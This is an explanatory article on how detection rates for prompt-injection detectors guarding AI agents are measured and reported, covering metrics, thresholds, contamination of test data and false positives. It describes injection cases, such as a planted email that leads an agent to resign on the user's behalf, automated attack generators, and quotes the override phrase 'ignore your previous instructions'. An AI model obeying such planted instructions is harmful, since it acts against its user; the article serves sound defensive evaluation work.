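# Reporting detection rates for AI agent security tools: what a credible claim must include

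## What a detection rate measures

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which someone plants text that makes the model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It matters most for AI agents, programs in which a model reads email, opens web pages and calls other software ("tools") on a person's behalf, because an agent can act on the planted instructions. Companies and open-source projects offer detectors, often called "guardrails", that screen text or actions and flag suspected attacks. A detector may be a trained classifier, a set of rules or a second language model acting as judge. Developers usually advertise a detector by its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags.

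OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against its browser agent. The attacker puts an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. This is an "indirect" injection because the instructions were in content the agent retrieved rather than in the user's request.

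### Where the detector sits

Text reaches an agent through several channels, and a detector can check any of them. One is the user's input. Another is the tool descriptions, which explain to the model what each tool does. Hiding instructions in these descriptions is called "tool poisoning", which *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) lists as one of the channels. A third is tool output, the text that a tool returns, such as a calendar entry, a database record or a confirmation message. A detector can also check the agent's proposed actions before they run.

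Commercial products differ in what they check. Microsoft's guardrails for its Foundry platform can intervene at the user input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. In Foundry, Prompt Shields looks for "user prompt attacks" only in the user input, and for "document attacks", meaning instructions hidden in third-party content, in both user input and tool responses. The guardrail in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* uses a language model to compare each tool call and tool output with the user's goal. If a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent also proposes to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, the guardrail flags the transfer.

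It also triggers in OpenAI's second example, where the weather tool returns the user's bank balance along with the temperature. That output contains no instruction. OpenAI's benchmark therefore counts more kinds of events than planted instructions, so a detection rate on it measures something different from a rate on injected emails.

What happens after a flag depends on the deployment. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies a deployment in which the detector screens every tool output before the agent sees it. If the detector flags an output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. Either response is sensible in an attack, but when the output is harmless, it keeps the agent from finishing the user's task. In one of the paper's test cases, an agent changes a banking password and the tool returns the message "Password updated." PIGuard, an openly available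 detector, gives that message a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

### Four counts, five scores

To test a detector, testers run it on inputs already known to be attacks or harmless and count four outcomes. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP), and an attack that passes is a false negative (FN). A flagged harmless input is a false positive (FP), and a harmless input that passes is a true negative (TN). The example below is invented and uses 2,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless tool outputs.

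| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,828 (TP) | 172 (FN) | 2,000 |
| Harmless tool outputs | 50 (FP) | 4,950 (TN) | 5,000 |

All the usual scores come from these four numbers.

| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall, or true-positive rate, TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 1,828 / 2,000 = 91.4% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 50 / 5,000 = 1.0% |
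| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 1,828 / 1,878 = 97.3% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs | 6,778 / 7,000 = 96.8% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 3,656 / 3,878 = 94.3% |

A seller could thus advertise this one run as 91.4%, 94.3%, 96.8% or 97.3% without stating anything false. If the seller advertises only "97% effective", a buyer will probably think that three attacks in a hundred get through, when in fact nearly nine do.

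Precision, accuracy and F1 also depend on how many attacks and how many harmless inputs the tester chose to include. A program that flags nothing would score 71.4% accuracy here, because 5,000 of the 7,000 inputs are harmless. Precision varies even more. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for these detectors, calculates that one detector's precision falls from 0.893 when a tenth of inputs are attacks to 0.070 when one in a thousand is, with the operating point unchanged. The detection rate and the FPR do not depend on this mix, since each is calculated from only one row of the table of counts.

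The detection rate has a different weakness, because a program can reach 100% by flagging everything. In the example, such a program would catch all 2,000 attacks and block all 5,000 harmless outputs. F1 protects against this less than its reputation suggests. The flag-everything program gets an appropriately low F1 of 44.4% with the totals above, but if the test had 200 harmless outputs instead of 5,000, its F1 would rise to 95.2%, higher than the score of the working detector in the table. Raucle's public leaderboard for injection detectors, raucle-bench, includes an always-block and an always-allow program beside the real products so that readers can see what a worthless detector scores on the same data.

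Some test sets contain only attacks. No false positive can occur on such a set, so precision is 100% for any detector that flags at least one item, and the FPR is undefined (zero divided by zero). A claim of "no false positives" would be true of any detector tested this way, so it is not evidence that a particular detector avoids them. Accuracy on an attack-only set equals the detection rate.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

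Most detectors produce a score, typically between 0 and 1, and flag whatever reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The threshold a detector runs at is called its operating point. It determines both the detection rate and the false positive rate (FPR), so a detection rate is incomplete without the FPR at the same threshold.

Plotting the detection rate against the FPR at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and random scoring gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before choosing a threshold, but it averages over the whole curve, including thresholds nobody would use because the detector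 would block a third or half of all harmless traffic.

OpenAI's results for its own guardrail show how misleading an average such as AUROC can be. The company tested several of its models as the judge on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them misaligned. With gpt-4.1-mini, the default, OpenAI reports an AUROC of 0.993 and a detection rate of 0.986 at a 1% FPR. With the smaller gpt-4.1-nano, the AUROC still looks respectable at 0.943, but the detection rate at a 1% FPR is 0.000. The smaller model does reach 80% recall at a slightly higher FPR. OpenAI gives its precision at that recall as 0.982, which works out at seven or eight false alarms among the 500 harmless conversations, or about 1.5%. The model probably gives its highest confidence score to a handful of harmless conversations, so any threshold that flags anything also flags those, which is two or three more false alarms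 than a 1% FPR allows. OpenAI's sample configuration sets the threshold at 0.7, but the results table has no detection rate for that setting.

The measure in that last comparison, "TPR at 1% FPR", is the detection rate at the threshold where the detector flags 1% of harmless inputs. Liu prefers it because a detector that screens every tool output processes far more harmless outputs than injected ones. In his results for tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, travel and banking tasks for agents, PIGuard at its default threshold caught roughly three-quarters of the injected outputs and flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones.

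The FPR need not be 1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives detection rates at 1%, 5% and 10%, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activity, uses 1% and 5%. When the tester set the threshold matters more. Liu sets it on the same harmless outputs that he then scores, which, as he notes, favours the detectors; in a real deployment, the operator has to choose it in advance. *Beyond AUROC* sets it on one group of harmless prompts and measures the resulting FPR on another. In the constructed example the FPR is exactly 1%, so 91.4% is also the detector's TPR at 1% FPR, but whether it would hold that rate on new traffic depends on how its makers set the threshold.

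A fixed default threshold can also mislead because false positives accumulate over long documents. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests a detector that cuts a long document into overlapping or adjacent pieces, called windows, and flags the whole document if any window looks suspicious. If each window has a false-positive rate p, and the windows err independently, a harmless document of N windows gets flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1% and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, that is 98%. The detector still ranked documents of this length almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9978. At the default threshold of 0.5, its recall stayed close to 1.000 almost everywhere, while false positives grew with document length. The paper concludes that F1 at a fixed threshold measures where the threshold sits rather than how well the detector works. A reported FPR therefore needs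 to specify whether it is per window or per document.

### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

The formulas assume two outcomes, flagged and not flagged. Many products have three: allow, review and block. Applying the formulas to these products requires a rule, called the decision convention, for whether "review" counts as flagged.

Suppose a detector faces 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages. Of the attacks, it blocks 100, sends 860 to a human reviewer and allows 40. Of the harmless messages, it blocks 10, sends 610 to the reviewer and allows 380. If review counts as a flag, the detection rate is 96.0% and the FPR is 62.0%. If only a block counts, they are 10.0% and 1.0%. Both pairs are correct, but a claim of "96% detection with 1% false positives" would mix the two conventions, counting review as a flag for attacks but not for harmless messages. Neither pair shows that a person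 has to read 1,470 of the 2,000 messages.

The invented numbers are plausible. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that the recall of one run of their own system was 94.77% or 0.80% depending on this choice, which they call the "decision convention". A report can state its rule in one sentence. For example, raucle-bench counts an alert or a block as positive and an allow as negative. Raucle separately reports how often a detector chose exactly the expected action.

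### Whether the agent obeyed

A detection rate measures how often the detector identifies an attack, while the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The two figures often appear in the same discussion, and readers can easily mistake one for the complement of the other.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that measured how often attacks succeed. Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also met set criteria for concealing it. There were 8,648 successes, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. An 8.5% success rate does not imply a 91.5% detection rate, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction has not necessarily noticed the attack, let alone reported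 it.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on its circumstances. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real attack email from 2025, written as a colleague's follow-up about restructuring. It worked in 50% of tests with one user request. OpenAI adds that filters between an agent and the outside world usually don't catch attacks this well developed, because recognising them is about as hard as recognising a lie.

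*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested indirect injections on two models with no other defence, and 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other. For the two production detectors it examined, the attacks that a detector missed succeeded about as often (39% to 44%) as those it caught (37% to 46%). At a 40% success rate, about 69 of the 172 missed attacks in the constructed example would take control of the agent. That gives the system an attack success rate of 3.4% across all 2,000 attacks, alongside its detection rate of 91.4%. If the same detector protected a model more likely to follow injected instructions, the attack success rate would rise without any change in the detection rate.

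Researchers who distinguish these measures have to define each label. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) does not count an attack as successful when the model merely quotes, translates or warns about the injected text, and it scores detectors separately on successful and failed attacks. *Beyond AUROC* interprets its detection rates as the share of attack prompts detected, not of harmful outputs prevented, after a manual audit found that the labels in two additional test sets did not reliably track actionable harm.

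A buyer who sees "91.4%" on a product page, with nothing beside it, therefore still has to ask:

- Had the detector, or the people tuning it, already seen these attacks or close relatives of them?
- How many harmless inputs did it flag, what kind of inputs were they, and how many false alarms would that mean in a day of the buyer's own traffic?
- Are the 172 misses spread across attack types, or does one type account for most of them?
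- Could the attacker see what the detector blocked and try again, and how often?
- Who chose the threshold, on what data, and which runs did the tester leave out?
- Did the test cover tool outputs or only typed prompts, and did a referral to a human count as a detection?
- Can an outsider obtain the data, the code and the decision on each test item, and arrive at the same number?
- What does the publisher gain from the figure, and does any testing standard or law oblige it to back the figure up?

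## Choosing test data the detector has not already seen

A detector can score well because it has learned to tell attacks from harmless text or because the test repeats its training data, and the detection rate alone doesn't show which. Whether testers can tell the difference depends largely on what they decide before running the test: where the attacks come from, whether to present them as bare prompts or inside full tool outputs, how to label each item, how to count repeats, and how to check for overlap with the training data.

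### Where the attacks come from

Testers can write their own attacks or take them from public datasets, from competitions in which people try to hijack an agent, or from programs that generate attacks automatically. Public datasets are the easiest to get. *PIDS-Bench* draws on three of them and adds attacks made from templates. One dataset, SPML Chatbot Prompt Injection, supplies 8,423 of the 9,225 attacks taken from the three, so most of the outside material reflects one group's idea of an attack. The benchmark's 16,637 harmless items started as prompts from four public chatbot collections and from templates, and GPT-4o mini reworded every one. A search for identical wording would therefore find little of this material in a detector's training data, even if the detector had trained on the originals.

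Detector developers can download the public datasets used to test their products. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, concedes that several public collections "almost certainly" appear in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern foundation model. Pretraining data is the general text a base model learns from before anyone adapts it to a task, and outsiders can rarely search it. The collections it names include BIPIA, a Microsoft benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and code answers. *Gate AI* lists as future work a test on attack patterns created after the base models' training data ends. A private test set also stays out of training data, but outsiders cannot inspect it.

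### Bare prompts or full tool outputs

All the harmless items in *PIDS-Bench* are prompts like those a person types to a chatbot, but an agent's detector mostly screens tool outputs. Liu designed his re-evaluation around this difference. He tested fifteen openly available detectors, and two general-purpose language models acting as judges, on three benchmarks with quite different inputs.

AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking tasks and returns tool outputs in YAML, which writes each field as a name followed by a value. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline and returns JSON, which wraps names and values in brackets and quotation marks. BIPIA consists of ordinary emails, tables and code answers rather than tool records, with an attack inserted at the start, middle or end.

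Formatting alone changes the results. When Liu removed the YAML field names from the AgentDojo outputs and gave PIGuard only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate stayed at about 73–74%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag that declares where a text came from. Changing the tag from "other" to "tool_result" cut its false-positive rate on harmless τ-bench outputs from 85.6% to 4.4%. Both changes are easy to make, but even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections at a stricter threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. A tester who reports only "AgentDojo" as the data source omits a setting that can change the false-positive rate threefold or more.

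### Labelling by comparison with a clean run

Whether an item is an attack can depend on what the user asked for, so a labeller who sees only the item's text may have to guess. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is content to summarise, and the agent should not send the report. But if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command.

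Liu avoids the guessing by controlling how the text got there. AgentDojo comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves each of its 97 user tasks. He ran those calls without a language model, in an environment containing no attack, and recorded the 339 outputs, which are therefore harmless. He then placed an attack at every point in the environment where a third party could write, repeated the same calls, and compared each new output with its clean counterpart. He labelled the new output as injected if the two differed and as harmless if they were identical.

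He first tried searching each output for the attack text. But AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it writes YAML, so the attack no longer matched the search string. As a result, he labeled every output carrying one of the three attack templates "harmless", and a detector's correct flag on any of them would have counted as a false positive.

τ-bench has no built-in place for attacks, so Liu chose one: the product name, which a marketplace seller would write. He appended instructions from InjecAgent, a separate collection of 62 attacks, and replayed the calls. That gave him 584 injected outputs to set against 1,533 clean ones. For BIPIA he used the benchmark's own insertion rules and obtained 2,435 injected and 1,200 harmless items.

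Replay works only if the tools return the same output twice. A tool that prints the current time or searches the live web would produce differences unrelated to an attack, so the tester would have to freeze or filter those fields first.

### Counting distinct items

Liu's main AgentDojo test has 585 harmless and 432 injected outputs. He replayed the same 339 calls once for each of three attack templates, and each template altered 144 outputs and left 195 untouched. On these counts, the 585 harmless items are 195 outputs that each appear three times. One false alarm among 195 is about 0.5% and two are just over 1%, so the threshold for measuring detection at a 1% FPR depends on one or two outputs. For the judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, Liu reports a detection rate of 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, and attributes the width to a few harmless outputs with high scores.

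Exact repeats like these are easy to find, but attacks that repeat one idea in new words are harder to spot, and automatic attack generators produce them in large numbers. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one succeeds. Against a small agent model, Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. *PIPETTE* then trained one copy of the agent to resist each collection and tested both copies against three attack methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful of these methods worked on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the other copy. Training on PISmith's collection also produced the weaker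 agent in two of the three other set-ups.

The test used only 40 tasks, so the two rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the team chose those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them. The test also concerned training agents, not scoring detectors. But the explanation He and colleagues offer applies to any collection made this way. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it gets the most reward by repeating that trick across tasks. Both generators have a feature meant to encourage variety, but it responds to wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their program could satisfy it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

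To count strategies instead of wordings, He and colleagues have a language model read each successful attack and describe how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as email addresses and account numbers. A second model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. They then look for a small "dictionary" of vectors from which all the descriptions can be rebuilt, by minimising

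½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X holds the descriptions, D holds the dictionary, and Γ records how much of each dictionary entry goes into each description. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt descriptions. The second penalises descriptions that use many entries, so that each entry comes to represent one recognisable strategy. The analyst can then merge near-identical entries and count those that remain.

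The dictionary also shows whether a collection covers attacks from elsewhere. A language model grades how fully the known strategies explain an unfamiliar attack, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine measurements. A generator that He and colleagues built to reward new strategies reached about 0.60. It also produced the most resistant agents and the largest of the three collections, at 8,299 attacks, so a large collection is not a drawback if it is varied. The number of strategies is less exact than it looks, because it depends on the chosen dictionary size and merging threshold. Help Net Security also reports that nobody has checked the grader against human judgement.

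A fixed list of techniques is simpler to apply. *SoK* (2026) provides one, called PIAtlas, which counts "ignore previous instructions" and a role-play persona as different techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) uses the 34 techniques in PIAtlas to compare attack tools. In a basic sweep, AutoPI's own tool produced 230 successful attacks covering 26 techniques. No competing tool covered as many techniques, although one had 788 successes. For PIMiner, one of the competitors, the three most common techniques appear in 93%, 74% and 72% of successful attacks (one attack can combine several techniques).

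Competition data has the same problem. LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, produced 208,095 unique attack samples, but Chang and colleagues note that they all belong to four scenarios, which set the attacker's goals. The samples may well vary more in wording and techniques than in goals.

A detection rate is also less certain when the test attacks repeat the same strategies. If the 2,000 attacks in the constructed example were independent, the 95% margin around 91.4% would be about 1.2 percentage points either way. Suppose they are instead 50 strategies in 40 wordings each. The standard correction divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per strategy and ρ is the correlation between a detector's results on two wordings of the same strategy. At ρ = 0.3, the 2,000 attacks are equivalent to about 157 independent ones, and the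 margin grows to 4.4 points. If the detector always catches or misses all 40 wordings of a strategy together, the test has only 50 independent results, and the margin is nearly 8 points.

### The same detectors on three benchmarks

Liu's results for all fifteen detectors and both judges follow, ordered by detection rate on AgentDojo. The false-positive rates are for clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold; Liu gives none for the judges on the full set of clean AgentDojo outputs. The detection rates are for AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate. All figures are percentages.

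| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
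| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
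| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

A team that chose its detector by BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which catches 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu compares whole rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, so the two benchmarks agree on which of two detectors is better about half the time. It is 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, so in each case the benchmarks agree on roughly two-thirds of detector pairs. None of the three correlations is statistically significant. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a modest real relationship, but a relationship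 that weak would still not be a reliable guide for a buyer.

False-positive rates on tool outputs range from 0% to over 90%, and they carry over between benchmarks much better than detection rates do. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks is 0.67 (p = 0.001), which means that about five in six pairs of detectors rank in the same order on both. However, a detector's false-positive rate on ordinary prose does not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Because one flagged output is enough to stop a task, ProtectAI v2 would block 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present, and PIGuard would block 59.8%.

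PIGuard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo is 29.5% here but 20.0% in the matched test, because the matched test leaves out the clean versions of the 144 outputs that an attacker can reach. By subtraction, PIGuard flags about 61 of those 144 clean versions, or 42%. At its default threshold it flags 73.1% of the attacked versions, but part of that detection rate comes from its tendency to flag these outputs even without an attack.

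### What the detectors had trained on

The developers of two of the fifteen detectors publish enough for an outsider to search the training data. After standardizing case and spacing, Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA text. He found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, along with the emails, tables and code answers surrounding them.

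BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contains 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, and none from the test half. Liu's 95.1% detection rate comes from the test half alone, and adding the training half raises it only to 97.9%. The test attacks were held out by the usual standards, but they came from the same generator as the training attacks and were inserted into the same kinds of document, so they gave the detector little that was new. PIGuard flags just 0.2% of BIPIA's harmless items at its default threshold, but 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code texts were also in the training data. A tester should therefore check every harmless collection for overlap with the training data, including "over-defence" sets of innocent prompts full of suspicious words.

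PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts, each paired with a generic task sentence. When the attacks were placed inside τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs carrying one of the nine it had never trained on. Training on the attack text gave it no measurable advantage once the surrounding material was new. Nine unseen attacks are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a detector that relied on memorized attack strings should have done much better on the 53 from its training data.

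Horizon-Labs' detector, by contrast, leads both agent benchmarks even though Liu found no BIPIA attack, AgentDojo template or InjecAgent instruction in the five public datasets in its training mix that contain injections aimed at agents. Its training examples were documents and tool responses with instructions planted in them, the same form that AgentDojo and τ-bench use. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, and that overlap in the attack text matters less. Consistent with this, when he replaced the three AgentDojo attack templates with five others and left the tool outputs unchanged, most of the leading detectors' scores changed by less than ten points, whereas switching benchmarks changed some by more than fifty.

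The explanation does not fit every row of the table. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on agent inputs, but it catches only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 catches 69.4%, though its documentation mentions no such training. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's templates resemble the direct injections in older training sets because they contain open commands to the model, such as "ignore your previous instructions". The detectors also differ in size, age and the length of text they accept, and only two training sets are open to inspection. The importance of form is therefore the best available explanation of the pattern, but it is not proven.

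The attack's goal also matters. Every attack in AgentDojo is meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes attacks meant to make the model do an unrelated, harmless task, and no detector or judge except PIGuard catches more than 39% of those. A high score on AgentDojo does not show how well a detector catches them.

Liu tested fixed lists of published attacks. An attacker who studied a particular detector would evade it more often, so he describes his detection rates as upper bounds. Both agent environments are simulations, and their outputs are tidier than those of real web pages or company databases. He chose the injection point in τ-bench himself, and another choice might have favoured other detectors. He left out commercial services, which do not release their models, so the table cannot be used to choose between them.

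### Searching for overlap

Liu's search finds only verbatim copies. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes a broader audit of fourteen public datasets, which uses each dataset in turn as the test set and the others of the same class as training data. The first measure is the share of test items that have at least thirteen consecutive words in common with the training data. The second compares meanings. A model turns every item into a vector, and the auditor records each test item's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training data, on a scale where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The audit counts duplicates at two similarity cut-offs, 0.70 and 0.85.

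Each measure misses duplicates that the other can find. The first misses paraphrases of the same template that don't share thirteen words in a row, and it can never match an attack shorter than thirteen words. Similarity scores depend on the model that produces the vectors, so a report that gives a duplicate rate should name the model and the cut-off.

How the tester handles the matches matters more than finding them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small guardrail model, reports scores before and after contaminated items were removed from its tests. On S-Eval, a set of attacks, recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784 after the removal of an entire contaminated category, on which the model had scored 0.996. The paper notes that this also changed the mix of attacks. On a Russian injection set, the model missed only four attacks, and recall stayed at 0.999 whatever was removed. The paper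 still does not treat that figure as an independent estimate, because the model had trained on part of the set.

If a model's training data is secret, its cutoff date can still show that a benchmark was released too late to be included. Llama-3.1-8B's training data ends in December 2023, about six months before AgentDojo's release, so Liu can say that the judge built on it had not memorised AgentDojo. Evaluators can also compare scores on public and newly written prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did this for ten guardrail models, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts, and interprets it as a sign of possible contamination. A drop that large is a good reason to distrust the public score, but it does not establish contamination, because the new prompts may also have been harder or different in style.

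### Leaving out a whole dataset

A developer who controls the training can run a stricter test by holding out whole datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 items and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it read them. He first scored the classifiers by ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the data together, trains on four-fifths and tests on the rest. He then trained on all but one dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

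With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996. Leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. Across four models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The official test portions that come with some of the datasets were no safer than shuffling, with an AUROC of 0.997. On one collection of password-extraction attempts, accuracy was 99.5% on the official test portion and 79.4% when the whole collection stayed out of training. On another dataset it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and on a third only from 97.9% to 96.7%. (The two columns come from differently sized samples, so these gaps are approximate.)

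Six of the datasets contain only malicious items and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label an Enron business email harmless from its format alone. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify an item's dataset using the same internal activity, and it was right 89.1% of the time. He does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole drop, since removing fourteen that he had identified barely changed the result. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

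Some of the drop may come from how AUROC was calculated. AUROC cannot be computed on a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pools the scores of many separately trained classifiers into one ranking, and those classifiers may not use the same scale. Pooling does not affect the drops in accuracy within single datasets. His malicious items also include harmful requests and jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so the size of the drop is not specific to prompt injection. Detection of tool-response injections depended heavily on the underlying model. When Fomin left InjecAgent out of training, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

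Fomin works for a security company, Zenity, and mostly tested classifiers he had built himself. His procedure requires retraining, so a buyer cannot repeat it on a finished product. The seller can repeat it, or at least mark which test sources also supplied training data. If two datasets were built by the same method, leaving only one of them out of training is not enough. When Fomin left out both collections of harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

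### What to state about the test data

A report can cover all of this in half a page. The entries below are invented for the example with 2,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless tool outputs.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Sources and versions | 1,400 attacked outputs from a public agent benchmark, version 1.2; 600 from attacks written for this test. All harmless outputs come from replayed tool calls. |
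| Dates | Benchmark downloaded 3 March 2026; new attacks written in April 2026; detector final on 28 February 2026; base model's training data ends June 2025. |
| Form | Complete JSON tool outputs with field names, submitted whole and tagged as tool results. |
| Labelling | Comparison with a clean run; two people read 100 random items and disagreed on one. |
| Distinct items | 2,000 attacked outputs contain 310 attack texts using 24 techniques from a named list; 5,000 harmless outputs, of which 3,900 are distinct. |
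| Overlap search | All fine-tuning data, for shared 13-word sequences and for similarity of 0.85 or more under a named model. Base model's pretraining data not available to search. |
| Result of the search | 240 attacked outputs matched, of which the detector had flagged 238. Detection rate 91.4% with them and 90.3% without. |

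## Measuring false positives on harmless material

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector had a precision of 97.3% in the constructed test, where attacks made up 2,000 of the 7,000 inputs. An agent in daily use probably meets attacks far more rarely, and the same detector at the same threshold would then raise mostly false alarms.

### Precision at a realistic base rate

How many alarms are false depends on the base rate, the share of all screened inputs that are attacks. Write π for the base rate, T for the detection rate and F for the FPR. Flagged attacks make up a share πT of all inputs, and flagged harmless inputs a share (1 − π)F. Precision is therefore

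πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

which is an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool outputs a day and 10 of them carry attacks. At a detection rate of 91.4% the detector catches about 9. At an FPR of 1% it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless outputs, so fewer than 1% of the day's alarms are real. If every flag goes to a human reviewer who spends two minutes on it, the company pays for about 34 hours of reading a day to find nine attacks. Perfect detection would hardly help, since it would raise the nine to ten and leave the thousand where it was.

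For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about nine harmless outputs a day, a false positive rate of roughly 0.009%. The table gives the precision at other combinations for a detector with a 91.4% detection rate.

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.4% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.4% | 48% |

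The same values recur along the diagonals because, when attacks are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of the FPR to the base rate. When the FPR and the base rate are equal, slightly under half of the alarms are real. A buyer who roughly knows the base rate can therefore estimate what FPR to ask for.

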